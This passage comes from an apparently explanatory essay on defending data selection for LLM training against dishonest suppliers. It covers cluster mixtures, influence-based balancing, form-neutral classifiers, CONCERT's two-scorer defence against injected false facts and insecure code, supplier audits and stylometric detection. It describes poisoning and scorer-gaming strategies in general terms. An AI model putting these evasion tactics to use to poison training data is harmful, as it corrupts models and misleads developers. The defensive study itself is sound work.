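Hand-made categories take work, and they may not match what a model needs. *CLIMB* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA project, uses clusters instead. It embeds the documents, sorts them into 1,000 clusters, and discards those with low quality scores. It then merges the remaining 240 into about 20 groups.

The search for a mixture has three rounds. The first trains small models on 64 mixtures of the groups and fits a predictor of benchmark performance. The next two train on 32 and then 16 more mixtures, drawn from those the predictor ranks highest. A one-billion-parameter model trained on the final mixture averaged 60.41% on six benchmarks, compared with 57.93% for random selection and 59.37% for RegMix, the method that Wettig and colleagues adapted.

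Diao and colleagues tuned the mixture on validation questions from three of the six benchmarks. On the other three, the lead over random selection was 2.4 points, almost the same as on all six. (One of the three is the harder version of a benchmark used for tuning.)

Because the weights depend on trained models, a supplier can't raise a group's weight just by making its texts look varied. But each weight applies to a whole group, so if a supplier's texts are added to a high-weight group after the search, the developer will sample them at that weight without first training a model to test them. Repeating the search after large purchases would help, but it would require more training.

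The search also doesn't optimize for breadth. Most groups in the best mixture had weights near zero, and four groups made up most of the mixture. Diao and colleagues used that mixture to continue training an existing model, and a more balanced one to train from scratch.

A method called BIDS balances data without any domain labels. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, start from estimates of how much each training example would help a model with each of a set of validation questions. They put the estimates for every question on the same scale, then pick examples one at a time. Each pick is the example i with the largest value of

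max_j [A_ij − average of A_kj over the examples k already chosen],

where A_ij is the rescaled benefit of example i for question j. After a few hundred mortgage texts, the average benefit for mortgage questions is already high, so another text of the same kind adds little.

A model trained on the 15% of the data that BIDS selected averaged 46.1 over seven benchmarks, compared with 45.7 for random selection and 45.2 for LESS, which uses the same kind of estimates without balancing them. The whole lead over random selection came from one instruction-following test, and BIDS was slightly worse on average on the other six benchmarks. Its lead was larger at smaller budgets (1.2 points when it kept 5% of the data).

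A supplier who knows the validation questions can write data to fit them. Burnat and Davidson list this among the ways a supplier could exploit a data market.

### Making form worth less

Quotas control how much of each subject a corpus contains, but a plain explanation of mortgages can still score lower than a weaker one that reads like an encyclopedia, and be left out as a result. To prevent that, the developer has to stop the classifier from giving text a higher score for its style.

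The likelihood ratio behind classifier scores shows what this requires. Split a text x into its form f and its content c. Then

r(x) = [p_HQ(f) / p_LQ(f)] × [p_HQ(c | f) / p_LQ(c | f)].

The first factor is a bonus for form alone. It equals 1 if, in the classifier's training data, each form is as common among the reference texts as among the ordinary web texts.

A developer could balance many features of a text's form at once, such as length, layout and vocabulary, by rewriting reference texts as forum posts and web pages as encyclopedia entries, then training on all versions with their original labels. If the labels are an LLM's grades, both versions of a page should get the same grade. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz trace a significant part of the problem to the LLM's grading, so having the LLM grade the rewrites separately would teach the classifier the same preference.

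No published study seems to have trained a pretraining filter this way and measured its flip rate. The nearest evidence comes from Namjoo and colleagues' cleaned training set for truth classifiers. Training on it raised the Llama-based classifier's score by 18 points on inverted pairs and lowered it by 2 on natural ones, a loss small enough to be due to chance.

A classifier that ignores form would also lose the benefit of a better mix of formats. When Wettig and colleagues changed only that mix, without judging individual pages, the benchmark average rose from 51.6% to 53.4%. A developer could keep this benefit by setting quotas for formats and using the classifier only to judge content. A supplier would then gain nothing by converting every text to the favoured format, because the quota for that format would fill up.

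#### Scoring a plain version

Another way to reduce the effect of form is to rewrite every text in one neutral style and score the rewrite. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies how to tell who contributed the ideas in a peer review, gives detailed instructions for such a rewrite. The first pass removes the first person, abbreviations, emphatic adjectives and hedges, and aims for sentences of 12 to 25 words. The second reduces each sentence to its central observation, so a suggestion to add some experiments becomes a statement that they are absent.

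That works for single sentences but would be too severe for training data, where an explanation's order and examples are part of its value. The rewriting model may also fill gaps or correct mistakes, so a poor text would get credit for the model's repairs. Running a large model over trillions of tokens to score them would also be very expensive.

Doing this with a sample from each supplier is more practical. If one supplier's average score falls by 1 point after neutral rewriting while the others' averages fall by 0.2, that supplier's scores probably depend heavily on form. A supplier who expects the check could pack texts with trivial facts, which would survive the rewriting.

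### Requiring two scorers to agree

A text tailored to one scorer may get a mediocre score from another, so combining scorers could make them harder to game. Developers already combine them for ordinary web data. *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025) put three quality scores, including those from FineWeb-Edu and *DataComp-LM*, on a common scale. Selecting data by all three produced better models than the FineWeb-Edu filter did, although a method that didn't rely on quality scores alone did better still.

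How the scores are combined matters more when suppliers adapt their data to the scorers. If a text is accepted whenever any one of several scorers rates it highly, a supplier needs to game only the weakest scorer. Averaging has a similar problem, because one very high score can make up for a low one.

Ren and colleagues propose a defence, CONCERT, that uses the worse of two scores. The developer first converts each scorer's results into percentile ranks, with 0 as the best. For a partner to the existing scorer, the developer picks the candidate whose ranks correlate least with it across the pool. Each record then gets

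g = max(rank from the existing scorer, rank from the partner),

and the developer keeps the records with the smallest g until the budget is full. A record in the top 1% for one scorer but only the top 70% for the other has g = 0.70. It loses to a record in the top 12% and top 20%, for which g = 0.20.

The tests used a budget of 15% and DEITA as the existing scorer.

| | False facts | Insecure code |
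|---|---|---|
| Partner | AlpaGasus | IFD |
| Enrichment with DEITA alone | 3.59 | 6.67 |
| Enrichment with both | 0.67 | 0 |
| Good records kept, using both | 96.2% | 89.5% |
| Good records kept, using the partner alone | 51.4% | 60.1% |

The defence lost between 4% and 11% of the good records, meaning the clean, high-value ones that DEITA would have chosen. This is far fewer than replacing DEITA with its partner would lose. By the enrichment identity, the share of false-fact records that got through fell from about 54% to 10%. The harm to the trained model's truthfulness fell by 75%, though in a single run. With the defence, the models trained on code wrote no insecure code in 270 test cases, compared with 153 for the models trained without it.

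These results depend on pairing a scorer with a suitable partner. AlpaGasus and IFD each resisted the relevant records on their own, and for code, IFD was the only candidate. Ren and colleagues report that an arbitrary partner doesn't make selection safe. IFD would have been a poor partner against false facts, because it concentrated them about as much as DEITA did. Low correlation over the whole pool is a sensible criterion for choosing a partner, but it doesn't guarantee that two scorers have different weaknesses.

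They also tested a supplier who knew both scorers and the rule for combining them. For each record, the supplier wrote up to 32 drafts and submitted the one with the best combined rank. No insecure code got through. In a pool of weaker false-fact records, enrichment rose from 0.44 to 0.56, still well below the 1.64 with one scorer. But the drafts came from a fixed generator. A supplier who changed how the drafts were written from round to round might do better, but they did not test this.

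Scoring 5,500 records on an H100 GPU took 0.97 hours with AlpaGasus and 0.069 hours with DEITA. Even the AlpaGasus run used little compute compared with fine-tuning. At AlpaGasus's rate, though, scoring a billion documents would take about 176,000 GPU-hours, so a pretraining filter would need to be paired with a much smaller scorer.

Agreement between two document scorers does not ensure that a dataset is broad. Both could correctly give high scores to a thousand good texts on refinancing. The three classifiers in the Wikipedia-style experiment would be especially weak as a combined check because they share an embedding model.

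### Auditing suppliers

CONCERT also checks whether the scorer selects any supplier's records suspiciously often. Suppose a pool has N records, the developer keeps k of them, and one supplier contributed n. If who supplied a record had nothing to do with its selection, the number X of that supplier's records selected would follow a hypergeometric distribution, the same one that describes drawing coloured balls from an urn without putting them back. The chance of x or more selections is

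P(X ≥ x) = Σ_{i≥x} C(n, i) C(N − n, k − i) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

If a developer selects 1,500 of 10,000 records, the expected number from a supplier of 100 records is 15. A count of 22 or more would occur by chance about 4% of the time, and a count of 30 or more about once in 10,000. A developer who tests 50 suppliers should therefore expect a few counts like 22. To account for this, Ren and colleagues apply Holm's correction, which here requires the smallest probability to be below 0.05/50, or 0.001. When they shuffled records among suppliers so that any differences between suppliers were due to chance, the corrected test flagged any supplier in 2.9% to 5.1% of simulations.

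The test detects unusual success, so it can flag an honest supplier whose data are better. This becomes more likely as suppliers contribute more records. If a supplier contributes 10,000 records to a pool of a million and the scorer selects 17% of them instead of the expected 15%, this small advantage has far less than a one-in-a-million probability of arising by chance. Ren and colleagues treat a flag as a reason for a review that takes quality into account. A buyer that automatically rejected flagged suppliers would punish the best ones.

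A dishonest supplier can weaken the audit by opening more accounts. In the example, the supplier with 30 selections out of 100 could split the records among ten accounts, each with 3 selections out of 10. A result at least that high happens by chance about 18% of the time, so none of the accounts would stand out. In Ren and colleagues' simulations, spreading the bad records over six suppliers cut the detection rate with Holm's correction to 28.5% for false facts and 17.25% for insecure code. With a less strict correction, the rates were 48% and 34%.

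Identity checks help by making each account cost money. In Burnat and Davidson's example of two suppliers whose data are worthless apart, a second account raises the dishonest supplier's share by a sixth of the total payment, and a third account raises it by another twelfth. If each extra account cost a tenth of the total payment, the supplier would stop at two.

### Judging many documents together

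A buyer can also check the texts for signs that several accounts, or several forms, have one origin. These signs may be too faint to see in a single document. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025, published at ICML 2026), Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews measured this for text that people try to pass off as human-written.

One detector used a style representation, an embedding trained to place texts by the same author close together even when their subjects differ. Given 100 examples of a language model's ordinary output, it had an average 95% chance of ranking a disguised machine text above a human one. Two standard detectors averaged 66% and 70%. A detector that had the same 100 examples but compared meaning instead of style averaged 73%, so the examples alone don't explain the advantage.

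No detector caught a stronger disguise on single texts. Rivera Soto and colleagues then averaged each detector's scores over several documents. This exposed one of the weaker disguises with five Reddit comments. The strongest went undetected with up to 50 comments but was detected with five blog posts.

Averaging works because random differences between documents cancel out while a shared difference remains. Suppose machine texts score on average 0.3 standard deviations above human ones, and the cut-off wrongly flags 1% of human sources. If the scores are normally distributed and independent, the detector catches about 2% of machine sources when it scores one document from each, 42% when it averages 50 and 97% when it averages 200.

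The supplier can dilute the signal by mixing in ordinary human text. If half of a batch is human text, the average difference halves, and the buyer needs four times as many documents to detect it as reliably. The supplier can also spread texts over many accounts, which leaves fewer documents to average in each one, unless the buyer already suspects that the accounts are related. Comparing the average style of two accounts might reveal the link, but two honest suppliers who use the same language model could look related too.

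Synthetic data can be good training data, so machine origin isn't a fault in itself. For the mortgage corpus, a more useful group test would compare what the texts say. The buyer could extract the claims from all the texts a supplier sends, merge those that mean the same, and count how many different claims remain per thousand texts. If 10,000 texts make the same 20 points, the count would be only two per thousand, which would reveal the repetition even though each text looks fine alone. This test is a proposal, and it would need a reliable way to recognise the same claim in different words.

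### Limiting feedback and refreshing tests

Every defence described so far is easier to defeat if suppliers can test drafts against it. A buyer can reveal less by reporting coarse bands instead of exact scores, or by reporting results only for whole batches, after a delay. Ren and colleagues describe a range of feedback from full scores to none, but they leave out the case where a supplier receives occasional accept-or-reject decisions over many rounds, which is probably the most common situation in a real data market.

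Suppliers can learn more from batch results than it may seem. A supplier who sends 1,000 texts in a single form and learns that the buyer accepted 15% knows that form's acceptance rate to within about 2 percentage points. With ten accounts, the supplier can test ten forms at once. Delaying results or combining several suppliers' results in one report slows this down, but a supplier who is paid for each accepted text always learns something from the payment. Zheng and colleagues' attack on a judge with a secret prompt also suggests that hiding details protects a scorer less than one might hope.

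Hidden tests become less reliable with reuse, even if no supplier sees them. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a scorer on the same 300 matched pairs, and every version has a true flip rate of 6%. If their errors are independent, the best version will appear to have a rate of about 3.4% by luck. The underestimate would be smaller if the versions made similar errors. Testing the best version on fresh pairs corrects the estimate. It therefore makes sense to keep one set for choosing between versions and a sealed set for the final check, and to replace the sealed set after use.

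Requiring both DEITA and IFD to approve a record kept out the insecure code in Ren and colleagues' experiments, and it didn't depend on hiding the choice of scorer from suppliers. Some developers might prefer to rotate scorers so that suppliers never know which one they face, but alternating between these two would have let the insecure code in whenever DEITA was in use.

Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding faults in a scorer, because they can't run it. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz could measure the effect of encyclopedic style only because anyone can download the classifiers they tested. Honest suppliers need some information too, because classifier filters can reject good text in dialect, and a supplier who isn't told why can't contest the decision.

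A buyer could publish the selection rule, the list of domains, and the flip rates for each form and domain, because these give a supplier little direct help in improving a draft. The scorer's weights, current cut-offs and unused test items would help a supplier much more, so the buyer could let independent testers examine them under an agreement not to share them. If the scorer becomes much easier to game when those testers have full access, the buyer should assume that a determined supplier will eventually get the same result.
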